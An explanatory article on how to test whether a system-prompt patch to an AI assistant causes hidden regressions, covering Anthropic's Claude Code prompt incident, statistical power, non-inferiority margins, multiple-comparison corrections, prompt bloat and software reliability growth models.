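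Users were already complaining that Claude's responses had got worse, partly because of two other changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, then fixed it on 10 April. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems.

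During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in that evaluation, or say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. A search through many lines and evaluations will find some drops by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the result matched in two models. Anthropic also says the line caused the drop "in combination with other prompt changes", so testing the same line in a different prompt might have shown no drop.

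Anthropic then announced tighter controls:

- It will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- It will keep removing lines to measure what each one does.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- It will apply changes meant for one model only to that model. The length limit had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
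- Any change that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.
- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

### Why a small drop is easy to miss

The refund patch could do similar damage. Suppose the assistant resolves 70% of billing conversations without human help, and the new line lowers this to 67%. The assistant would then resolve 1,500 fewer conversations a day, as many as the false promises the patch prevents by cutting their rate from 4% to 1%.

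To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance threshold with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing it, a team that uses separate random conversations for each prompt needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations per prompt. For 70% and 67%, this comes to about 3,760. If the 3% were relative, the rate would fall only to 67.9%, and the team would need about 7,600.

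Pairing the tests helps a great deal. If d is the share of tests whose outcome differs between the two prompts, the team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs. Suppose 9% of conversations go from resolved to unresolved and 6% go the other way. Then d is 15%, and about 1,300 pairs are enough. With 300 tests per prompt, the chance of detecting the fall is about 12% without pairing and 27% with it.

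The net change can leave out far more changed answers than this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared language models with compressed versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. In 1,707 comparisons, the share of answers that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the change in the overall score. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the two versions got different questions right. Compression differs from a prompt edit, but a team that compares only overall scores before and after a patch could miss broken cases in the same way.

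A team that knows where to look can detect damage with far fewer conversations. If all the damage falls on disputed charges, which make up a tenth of conversations, a 3-point fall overall means a 30-point fall in disputes. If the assistant also used to resolve 70% of disputes, the team could detect that fall with about 40 dispute conversations per prompt instead of 3,760 random ones. *CASPER* (2026) recommends tracking regressions in such slices, groups of related cases on which the model performs about equally well. A single case is too noisy, and an overall average can hide the damage. However, the team has to choose slices that match the damage, and an unexpected side effect may be spread across several of them.

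### Deciding in advance how much loss to accept

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result is consistent both with no difference and with too few tests to find one. Suppose the company runs 300 paired tests, in which 27 conversations get worse and 18 get better. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.23, so the team reports no significant drop. The observed drop is still 3 percentage points, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is 6.7 points, or more than 3,300 conversations a day.

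A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin m, the largest loss it will tolerate. In the formulation of *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), the starting hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least that much:

- H₀: p_new − p_old ≤ −m
- H₁: p_new − p_old > −m

The team accepts the patch only if the lower confidence bound on the difference is above −m, where m is the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the 300 tests don't justify accepting the patch, because their lower bound is −6.7. Under this rule, running too few tests makes the team less likely to accept the patch.

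If the patch changes nothing, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is about (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m². The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% risk of accepting a patch that is worse by the full margin. If the patch does some harm, the team has to replace m with the margin minus the true loss.

| Tolerated loss | Conversations a day | Pairs needed if the patch does no harm | Pairs needed if it costs 1 point |
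|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,500 | 1,030 | 2,320 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 2,320 | 9,270 |
| 1 point | 500 | 9,270 | The patch should fail |

These figures again assume that 15% of outcomes differ between the prompts. Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests, which must rule out a large change in either direction. If the true resolution rates are equal, the number of pairs from that formula gives an equivalence test only about 60% power, and reaching 80% requires nearly 40% more pairs. The company doesn't need an equivalence test, because it wouldn't object to resolving more conversations.

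The team has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that finds a loss of up to 2.6 points could choose a margin of 3 and accept the patch. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, notes that regulators require the margin to be set in advance in non-inferiority trials of medical treatments. It uses 2 points for its own comparisons and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences. The company might accept a 2-point loss in the share of conversations resolved, but only a much smaller loss in conversations where a customer is owed an approved refund.

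People often claim that a change made nothing worse without first setting a numerical margin for what counts as worse. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated such a margin in advance.

Small permitted losses also add up. Ten patches that each lower the score by 1.5 points could all pass a test that allows a 2-point drop from the previous version, yet together they would lower it by 15 points. To prevent this, the company should also compare each release with a fixed older version, as EvalRx does.

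### Checking many behaviours at once

A prompt line can affect anything, so the team has reason to check many behaviours. Suppose it checks 20, and the patch has changed none of them. With a 5% significance threshold for each, the chance of at least one significant difference is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%,

if the tests are independent. Some of these false alarms would be apparent improvements, but the chance of at least one apparent decline is still about 40%. A team that rejects every patch with an apparent decline would throw away many harmless ones.

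The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here from 5% to 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it also makes real damage harder to detect. The 1,300 pairs that had an 80% chance of revealing a 3-point fall now have a 41% chance. Restoring the 80% chance takes about 2,490 pairs for each behaviour. If each behaviour needs its own conversations, that comes to nearly 50,000 pairs, as many conversations as the company's customers start in a day. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for leaderboards, where every added model brings more comparisons.

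The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The team sorts its 20 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × i/20, where i is its place in the list. It reports the differences for that p-value and all those before it. This finds more real damage than Bonferroni when a patch has harmed several behaviours. If the patch has harmed only one, that behaviour's p-value usually still has to be no greater than 0.25%.

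Before a release, missing real damage may be worse than investigating a false alarm. The company could therefore retest only the behaviours flagged at the 5% threshold, using fresh conversations. With 20 unchanged behaviours, the first test would produce one false alarm on average.

Non-inferiority tests create the opposite problem. If the team releases a patch only when all 20 behaviours pass, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests to guard against harm. A patch that is unacceptably worse on even one behaviour has at most a 5% chance of passing that behaviour's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all 20. But a harmless patch with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 1% chance of passing all 20. With a 2-point margin, raising that to 80% would take about 5,800 pairs per behaviour instead of 2,320. It would be more practical to test a shorter list of behaviours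 that customers depend on, with wider margins for the less important ones.

### Fixing some cases and breaking others

*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that store past conversations and answer questions about them. An agent repeatedly looks at which questions the system got wrong and edits a component that every question shares, such as a search setting or the prompt for writing answers. The researchers counted how many questions each edit fixed and how many it broke.

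In one case, a new answer prompt corrected the answer to one question but made the answer to another wrong. In another system, two edits to the answer prompt didn't change the retrieved information, but 12.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. More often, edits caused errors by changing what the system retrieved. The retrieved information had changed for 427 of the 499 questions that went from right to wrong.

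Edits aimed at the stage that caused the most failures fixed 34% to 41% of them, compared with 8% to 20% for other edits. But in two of the three systems, both kinds of edit caused wrong answers on about 4% to 6% of the questions that had previously been answered correctly. Some of these new errors were noise, since about 3% of all outcomes changed when the researchers reran an unedited system of this kind.

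When a system already works well, even a low rate of breakage can cancel out the benefit of a fix. The company's assistant avoids false promises in 96% of conversations. If a patch eliminated false promises but caused some other failure in 4.2% of the conversations that used to go well, it would break as many conversations as it fixed. If it eliminated only half the false promises, a 2.1% failure rate would be enough.

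Fang and colleagues tried a stricter rule for accepting edits in one system. They evaluated each version twice, ignored questions whose two results differed, and kept an edit only if it fixed more questions than it broke. They also showed a separate agent the broken questions and asked it to narrow the edit. In their main experiment, these changes cut lasting breakages from 2.5 to 1.4 per edit. Accuracy on held-out questions varied less from run to run, but its average didn't improve by a statistically significant amount.

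Prompt instructions that sound good in general can still make a model worse at some tasks. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added different instructions to the prompts of two small open models. Stricter instructions on output format made both models better at extracting structured data. But when Commey added generic rules to the prompt for a task that required the model Qwen 2.5 to answer from documents and cite them, acceptable answers fell from 26 of 30 to 9. The 30 cases came from a smaller handwritten set, but a fall this large is hard to attribute to chance.

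A patch can break software that reads the assistant's output. The company's billing system might require the assistant to end each conversation with a code in a fixed format. If the new line leads the assistant to add a polite caveat after the code, the billing system may be unable to read it, though a customer would see nothing wrong. Zhu, in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, found that small prompt edits could make a model abandon a required three-part format, although some edits improved its adherence to the format. Zhu also found that rewording a model grader's prompt produced large score changes on identical answers, so a team that edits the assistant's prompt and the grader's prompt together can't tell which edit changed the score.

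A patch can strongly change its target behavior without visible damage elsewhere. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a short prefix of numbers, which a model reads before the user's text, to make the model imitate a safer one. The prefix greatly reduced toxic output, and the text remained about as fluent as the safer model's. The plain instruction "Generate safe responses" made little difference. Fluency is a narrow check, though, and an operator who rents a model usually can't add this kind of prefix.

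### What happens as instructions accumulate

Fixes tend to stay in the prompt. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md in 1,867 software projects. Coding agents read these files at the start of a session, much as a chatbot reads its system prompt. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over the file's lifetime, and the median file ended with 39 instructions.

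About two thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through their first rewrite, after which they grew faster than before. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* describes the same pattern in a single project, where the rules grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. The owner cut them by about a third, and they grew by another 27% over the next three weeks.

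Chakrabarti argues that prompts grow because people forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to delete it. Testing the prompt without the instruction may not show whether it is needed, because another line may produce the same behavior. Chakrabarti proposes writing the reason beside each instruction, in a comment that is shown to maintainers but not to the working model. In a simulation in which AI agents maintained prompts for 51 rounds, prompts without comments ended up 211% larger than a reference prompt, while prompts with comments ended up 1.4% larger. Both kinds satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions brought no benefit.

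More instructions can make a model less likely to follow each one. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave models up to 20 instructions chosen at random from a list of 22, such as "use the word 'therefore'" or "write at most 50 words". Three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but when given 20, they followed 60%, 43% and 20% of them. Part of this drop was unavoidable because some instructions contradict each other. About 82% of random sets of 20, for example, would include both a 50-word maximum and a 150-word minimum. But about 12% of the compatible pairs also failed much more often than expected. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) likewise attributes part of the decline to instructions that are compatible but hard to follow together.

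Some studies count an answer as a success only if it obeys every rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that, as instructions are added, this success rate falls faster than the rate for individual instructions, as expected. If a model follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently, it will follow all of them only 45% of the time.

Arithmetic doesn't explain the whole decline. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow. Claude Sonnet 5's results fell well below what its reliability with 10 rules would predict.

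| Number of rules | Essays that obeyed every rule | Expected if each rule stayed as reliable as with ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

If anything, the comparison favors the model, because the added rules only required or banned particular words. Five more demanding rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, were present at every level. With 80 rules, the other four models each wrote a perfect essay at most 2% of the time, whatever the format of the list.

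An instruction can also make a model worse at the task itself. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Mittal in which requiring a certain form of answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Kutomanov also measured how many simple word-replacement rules GPT-4o mini could follow at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. It could follow about 37, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing.

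An experiment with coding agents points the other way. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions in which Claude models had to begin every function they wrote with a particular comment. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file, the position of this rule, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Compliance was 60% with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line file, and about 64% both with and without the contradictory instruction.

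These results are compatible with the steep declines elsewhere, because McMillan measured one simple rule surrounded by varying amounts of other material, while Anand and Chattaraj and Eliav gave models many rules to satisfy in the same answer. The number of rules each answer must satisfy may therefore matter more than the length of the prompt. Compliance also depended more on the task than on the layout of the file, ranging from 45% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar to 84% when it wrote a new button.

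In McMillan's experiment, a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by roughly 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for contradictions. The evidence is weaker for position and number of files, where the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 6 percentage points. If the drop that led Anthropic to remove its length limit was 3 points, an effect twice that size could have gone undetected in these two comparisons.

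## What a history of fixes can show

A prompt with dozens of fixes also has a track record. If the assistant failed less and less often as the team added them, the latest version may well be the best so far, and the team will want to count that trend as evidence for it. Engineers have tried to do this with ordinary software since the early 1970s, using reliability growth models. These models use a record of failures and fixes to estimate how often the current version fails and to predict how that rate will change if the fixing continues.

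Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains the appeal of growth models. Testing only the final version requires fewer assumptions, but many projects can't run enough of those tests to support the limit they need. A growth model also uses the results from every earlier version, though the team has to assume that the trend will continue and that the last fix did no harm.

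### Three models of a falling failure rate

The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 is one of the earliest. A program starts with N faults, each of which adds the same amount φ to the failure rate, and programmers remove one fault after each failure. In the notation of Tian's *Software Reliability and Safety* (2023), the failure rate before the i-th failure is

z_i = φ(N − (i − 1)).

Suppose the company's assistant had 23 faults, each causing a false promise in 0.17% of conversations. Its failure rate would start at 3.9% and fall by 0.17 percentage points with each fix. After 20 fixes, three faults would remain and the rate would be 0.5%.

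The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 replaces these steps with a smooth curve. Let m(t) be the number of failures that testers expect to have seen by time t, and let a be the number they would expect to see if they never stopped. The model makes the rate of new failures proportional to the number still to come:

dm/dt = b(a − m).

The remainder a − m therefore shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time, like a radioactive sample. Since testers start with m = 0, the remainder at time t is a · e^(−bt), and the expected number of failures so far is

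m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

*Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024) states that the model assumes programmers immediately remove the defect behind each failure and introduce no new ones.

Bev Littlewood and John Verrall dropped the assumption of perfect fixes in a model they published in 1973. They treated the failure rate after each fix as a random quantity, because nobody knows how well the fix worked. The rate before the i-th failure follows a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like or skewed curve over positive numbers, with mean

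α / ψ(i), where ψ(i) = β₁ + β₂ · i.

If β₂ is positive, the average rate falls as the fixes accumulate, but any single fix can raise the actual rate. For example, if α is 2 and ψ grows by 10% with each fix, the average rate falls by 9% each time, but 46% of fixes raise the actual rate. If the data show no improvement, the fitted β₂ will be near zero or negative.

### Fitting a curve to 20 failures

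Suppose the team had more slowly tested the assistant in four rounds of 300 random conversations, editing the prompt after every false promise, instead of writing one new line. Suppose also that the rounds had produced 9, 6, 3 and 2 failures.

To fit the Goel–Okumoto model, let x = e^(−300b) be the share of the remaining failures that is still left after one more round. The expected number of failures in round k is a(1 − x)x^(k−1). The method of maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed log most probable. Numbering the rounds from 0 to 3, the average round in which a failure occurred was (0 × 9 + 1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2)/20 = 0.9. The best x makes the model's average the same:

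(x + 2x² + 3x³) / (1 + x + x² + x³) = 0.9, so x ≈ 0.597.

The other values follow. a is 20/(1 − x⁴), or about 22.9, and b is −ln(x)/300, or about 0.0017 per conversation.

| Round of 300 conversations | Failures in the log | Failures expected from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | not yet run | 1.2 |

The current failure rate is b times the 2.9 failures still to come, which is 0.50%, or about 250 false promises a day, half of what the owner will accept. But slower declines also fit this log reasonably well. Even if the model is exactly right, the approximate 95% upper bound on the current rate is 1.3%.

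The model may also be wrong in a way we can't detect from the log. A curve that levels off at 0.5% fits the same 20 failures almost equally well. After four more rounds, the Goel–Okumoto curve predicts about 32 false promises a day, while the other curve predicts at least 250. A fifth round wouldn't be enough to tell which curve is right, because the Goel–Okumoto curve predicts 1.2 failures in it and the other about 1.8.

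*An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) shows how people can conclude more from a fitted curve than the data support. Huynh fitted a growth curve to 14 days of failures from an IBM project. The curve steepened throughout those days, so failures were arriving faster and faster. When Huynh extended it to 21 days, it began to flatten at about day 14.6. That turning point comes from the formula and lies beyond the last observation, but a manager could take it as a sign that the fixes were about to slow the failures.

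Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no growth model is accurate in all cases, and that nobody can tell in advance which one suits a given program. They suggested running several models on the same record, comparing each model's earlier predictions with the failures that followed, and gradually learning which to rely on. That takes a long record, and 20 failures are too few to show which model is more accurate.

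### Why later fixes achieve less

A model's predictions may be disappointing even when they are accurate. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from tests of a military-style command and control system. After every ten failures, they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure.

| Failures fixed | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Test time divided by mean time |
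|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 71 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After nearly 21 hours of running and 130 fixes, the system still failed about every 18 minutes. Littlewood reports that every data set his research centre analysed showed similar diminishing returns.

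The explanation is that some faults cause failures more often than others. A fault that causes frequent failures tends to show up early, so programmers remove it early and gain a lot. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one of them helps less. The Jelinski–Moranda model doesn't capture this because it gives every fault the same φ. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) contrasts it with a later model by Littlewood, in which later fixes bring smaller improvements.

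Faults can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Using IBM data, Edward Adams sorted the faults in nine products into eight classes by their mean time to cause a failure. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. At most 1.1% of any product's faults were in the most troublesome class, where each fault caused a failure every 19 months on average.

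Dividing each class's share of faults by its mean time gives its share of failures. In the first product, the two most troublesome classes held 1.9% of the faults but caused about 66% of the failures. The 5,000-year class held 34% of the faults and caused 0.7% of the failures. A team could therefore prevent most of the failures by removing a few faults, then spend years working on the rest with almost no effect on the failure rate.

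For the same reason, the number of fixes is a poor measure of progress. Nineteen of the company's 20 edits might deal with situations that customers rarely bring up, while the other, about disputed charges, produces nearly all the improvement.

### The effect of the last fix

Most growth models treat fixes as perfect, or average out the bad ones to find the long-term trend. Littlewood and Strigini note that a model can fairly easily allow for a fix that does nothing, by adding a parameter for the probability of that outcome. A fix that introduces a new fault is much harder to model, because there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program.

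The earlier record doesn't show whether the latest fix introduced a new fault. A team can use the share of its past fixes that went wrong to estimate the chance that this one did, but the estimate doesn't rule out a bad fix. To be confident that the program is even as reliable as it was before the last failure, an assessor needs to be confident that the fix added no new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to get that confidence seems to be to run the fixed program for a long time without seeing a failure from the fix.

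The company's log shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one edit in 20 goes badly wrong and makes the assistant promise refunds in 10% of conversations. If the curve's estimate of 0.5% holds for the other 19, the expected rate for the latest version is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.98%.

A small chance of a bad edit has nearly doubled the estimate.

For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends the cautious approach of treating the program after a fix as a new program and counting only the failure-free running since then. Suppose the company's last failure came in the 1,110th conversation, and the current prompt has passed only 90 since. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3.3%, compared with 1.3% from the growth model and a best estimate of 0.5%.

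Littlewood also grants that bad fixes may not be too serious a problem at the moderate levels of reliability for which growth models were designed. A limit of 1% is moderate by the standards of aircraft or reactors. But the company can run another few hundred conversations on the final prompt within hours, so it has little reason to rely on the trend. The growth curve is more useful for planning, such as judging whether another four rounds of edits are likely to be worth the effort.

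Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from Adams that the reliability of some large systems levels off after a very long series of fixes. By then, another fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

### Does a language model have faults to remove?

Growth models assume that failures come from separate faults, that a fix removes one fault for good, and that people keep using the software in the same way. Prompt fixes fit each assumption less well than fixes to ordinary code do.

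A fault in a program is a piece of code that someone can find and rewrite. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have something comparable in recurring types of error. They expect a small number of these types to account for most failures as long as the tasks, tools and standards of a deployment stay fixed. They cite a catalogue that sorts the errors of 83 models into 17 categories, and a study in which two error types covered 86% of failures on the coding benchmark HumanEval.

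The HumanEval figure is weaker support than it seems, because one of the two types, the assertion error, covers any program that failed a check on its output, whatever the reason. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose such categories and that the labels may not match the underlying causes. They also report that fixes usually act on the type they target, but that the combined effect of several fixes is only roughly the sum of their separate effects.

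Their framework has its own version of diminishing returns. They postulate that after T failures, testers will have found at most

A + σ ln T

distinct types, where A and σ are constants for the deployment. With their planning value of 1.85 for σ, finding five more types would take about 15 times as many failures if the formula holds closely. This is a working assumption based on published catalogues. Nobody has yet measured how the number of types grows within one fixed deployment, though the company could do so with its own log.

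If failures do fall into types, testers can also use the log to estimate roughly how likely they are to see a new type. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses an estimator that I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing. If testers make n observations and s types of defect appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of an unseen type is about s/n. Suppose the unpatched assistant makes 48 false promises in 1,200 random conversations, and six of the causes appear only once. Then even a patch that eliminated every known cause would leave a failure rate of about 6/1,200, or 0.5%.

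This method needs no growth curve because it describes a single version. Its result depends on how finely the team sorts the failures, since narrower categories produce more causes that appear only once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n an upper bound because it is never too low on average, but it is often too low in a single sample. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, s/n was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time, so the company should not treat it as a 95% confidence bound.

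The second assumption, that fixes are permanent, holds fairly well for ordinary programs, because removing a fault ends the failures it caused. But a new prompt line usually just makes a failure less likely, and later additions to the prompt or a model update can weaken its effect. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) warns that AI systems may contain intrinsic errors that no one can remove, so their reliability might never approach 100% however long the testing continues. This is a reason to take seriously the curve that levels off at 0.5%.

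A growth model also depends on the mix of requests staying the same while the log is growing. If disputed charges, where the company's assistant fails most, became half as common during the four rounds, the overall failure rate would fall from 4% to 2.5% even if the edits fixed nothing. In a growth model, that drop would look like an effect of the edits.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a study of security flaws, points out that new releases and configuration changes keep adding flaws to a system. Classical models instead describe a fixed pool of flaws that slowly shrinks. An assistant whose prompt changes every week for reasons other than fixing flaws is in much the same position as the systems in the study.

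### Growth models and AI so far

No published study appears to have fitted a growth model to a log of prompt fixes. The closest work applies parts of the theory to language models but doesn't track how fixes change them.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats each run of an AI agent as a chain of states, such as planning or calling a tool, that ends in success or failure. When failures are rare, the mathematics of this chain approaches the Goel–Okumoto model. But the method describes how one version behaves during a task, and the main test of its predictions used simulated agent systems. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. They also study a single, unchanging version,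 and they assume that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones.

Researchers have fitted growth models to other kinds of AI. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes fitting one to an AI system's failure counts, and *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) uses such models to forecast outages of machine-learning services. An outage is much easier to record than a false promise, because nobody has to interpret a reply.

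Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the most instructive example. They analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California. For each company, they modelled the expected number of these events in month t as

miles driven × e^(α + βt),

so a negative β means that the cars became more reliable per mile. For Waymo, β was −0.021, or about 2% fewer events per mile each month. At first this looked like weak evidence of improvement, with a standard error of 0.011. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as the model assumed. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from no change. The improvement at Cruise and Pony AI held up after the same correction, while Zoox showed no trend.

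A team with a log of prompt fixes would face both difficulties in that analysis. It needs to know the number of conversations behind each count, which is the equivalent of miles driven. A folder of complaints usually lacks this number, so a month with few complaints could mean a better assistant or fewer customers. False promises may also come in bursts, for instance after a billing error, and a statistical model that ignores the bursts will make a trend look more certain than it is.

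Pan and colleagues count a policy change as a repair, as in a growth model, but they also call for new tests of anything affected by a change to the prompt, model or tools.

### How much a patched version inherits

A prompt's good record may not carry over to a new version, even if only one line has changed. Mechanical engineers often build trust by improving a proven design in small steps, leaving each version in service long enough to collect a good record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this works only if the effects of each change are simple and well understood. Reinforcing one part of a structure, for example, can shift the strain to another part that can't bear it. A change to a prompt is unlikely to have such contained effects, because the model reads every line of the prompt in every conversation.

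Regulators nevertheless accept arguments of this kind. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an assessor can conclude if they believe a new system is probably no worse than its predecessor.

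They used conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, and few assessors could defend one in detail. In the conservative version, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, then calculate the result using the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the old system's failure rate is known to be pA, and the assessor is c confident that the new version is no worse. With probability c, the new rate is at most pA. With probability 1 − c the new version is worse, and nothing in the stated beliefs says by how much, so it might fail every time. The expected failure rate can therefore be as high as

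c · pA + (1 − c) · 1 = 1 − (1 − pA)c.

For the company, pA is 4%. If the team is 90% confident that the patch did no harm, the expected rate of false promises can be as high as 13.6%, or 6,800 a day. The maximum falls to 5.0% at 99% confidence and to 4% with complete certainty. If the team is also only 99% sure that the old rate was 4% or less, the maximum at 90% confidence rises to 14.6%.

Nobody expects a new line about refunds to make the assistant promise one in every conversation, and a single passed test is enough to rule that out. After n passes, the worst-case expected rate is the largest value, over all rates z above pA, of

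[c · pA(1 − pA)^n + (1 − c) · z(1 − z)^n] / [c(1 − pA)^n + (1 − c)(1 − z)^n].

One passed test lowers the figure from 13.6% to 6.5%, because the most damaging possibility is now a patch that fails about half the time. Further passes also rule out milder kinds of harm. The table shows this for the company's belief and two others, assuming the tests are random and independent.

| Belief before testing | No tests | 10 passes | 300 passes |
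|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the new rate is no worse than 4% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 4.01% |
| 50% sure the new rate is at most 0.1% | 50% | 2.7% | 0.19% |
| 10% sure the new rate is at most 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.47% |

The first row never falls below 4%, however many tests the assistant passes. "No worse than 4%" is consistent with a patch that did nothing and left the rate at exactly 4%. The most pessimistic prior assigns all the probability to that rate, and test results can't add probability to a rate that started with none. Yet the binomial calculation showed that 300 random passes would be strong evidence against a rate of 4%. The belief that the patched version is no worse than the old one is therefore the wrong starting point for the tests when the old version was unacceptable.

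The other two rows start from a belief about the new version. A team that gives the patch a 10% chance of reaching a 0.1% failure rate can claim an expected rate below 0.5% after 300 passes, even in the worst case. The team might justify the 10% from its own record if several earlier patches proved that good in use. Littlewood and colleagues show that some confidence in a failure rate of exactly zero removes the floor altogether. That belief is hard to defend for a model that samples its words, but some confidence in a small, nonzero rate such as 0.1% gives most of the same benefit.

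Evidence from the old version is more useful when that version was already good. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old failure rate was at most 0.1% and 90% sure that the replacement is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate then falls to 0.51% after ten passes and to 0.10% after 1,000. So the refund line's record would help the company most at the next patch. If the line has cut false promises to 0.1% and the team then adds an instruction about callbacks, it can use that record and a modest number of new tests to check that false promises are still rare.

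### Why the old record is too generous a prior

An assessor may instead use everything known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. This gives the new system no credit for any improvement. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it can still be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one.

For example, suppose the company had never measured the assistant's old failure rate and considered 0.1% and 4% equally likely. If it uses these beliefs as the prior for the patched assistant, 300 passes almost eliminate the 4% possibility, because an assistant with that failure rate would hardly ever pass all 300 tests. The expected failure rate is then 0.10%, or about 50 false promises a day.

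Now suppose the patch made a real difference where one was needed. If the old rate was 0.1%, it stayed there, and if it was 4%, it fell to 0.5%. The new version is no worse in either case, and its expected rate before testing is lower, at 0.3% instead of 2.05%. But an assistant with a rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing 300 tests, so a clean run no longer eliminates the worse possibility. The expected rate after the tests is

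(0.5 × 0.1% × 0.741 + 0.5 × 0.5% × 0.222) / (0.5 × 0.741 + 0.5 × 0.222) = 0.19%,

where 0.741 and 0.222 are the chances of passing all 300 tests at each rate. That is about 96 false promises a day, nearly twice the figure from the supposedly cautious prior.

The patch lowered the failure rate from one that the tests would have caught to one that they often miss. A partly successful fix is likely to end up at a middling rate like this, but the old system's distribution of failure rates leaves such rates out. Even an assessor who is certain that the patch helped doesn't know how much it helped.

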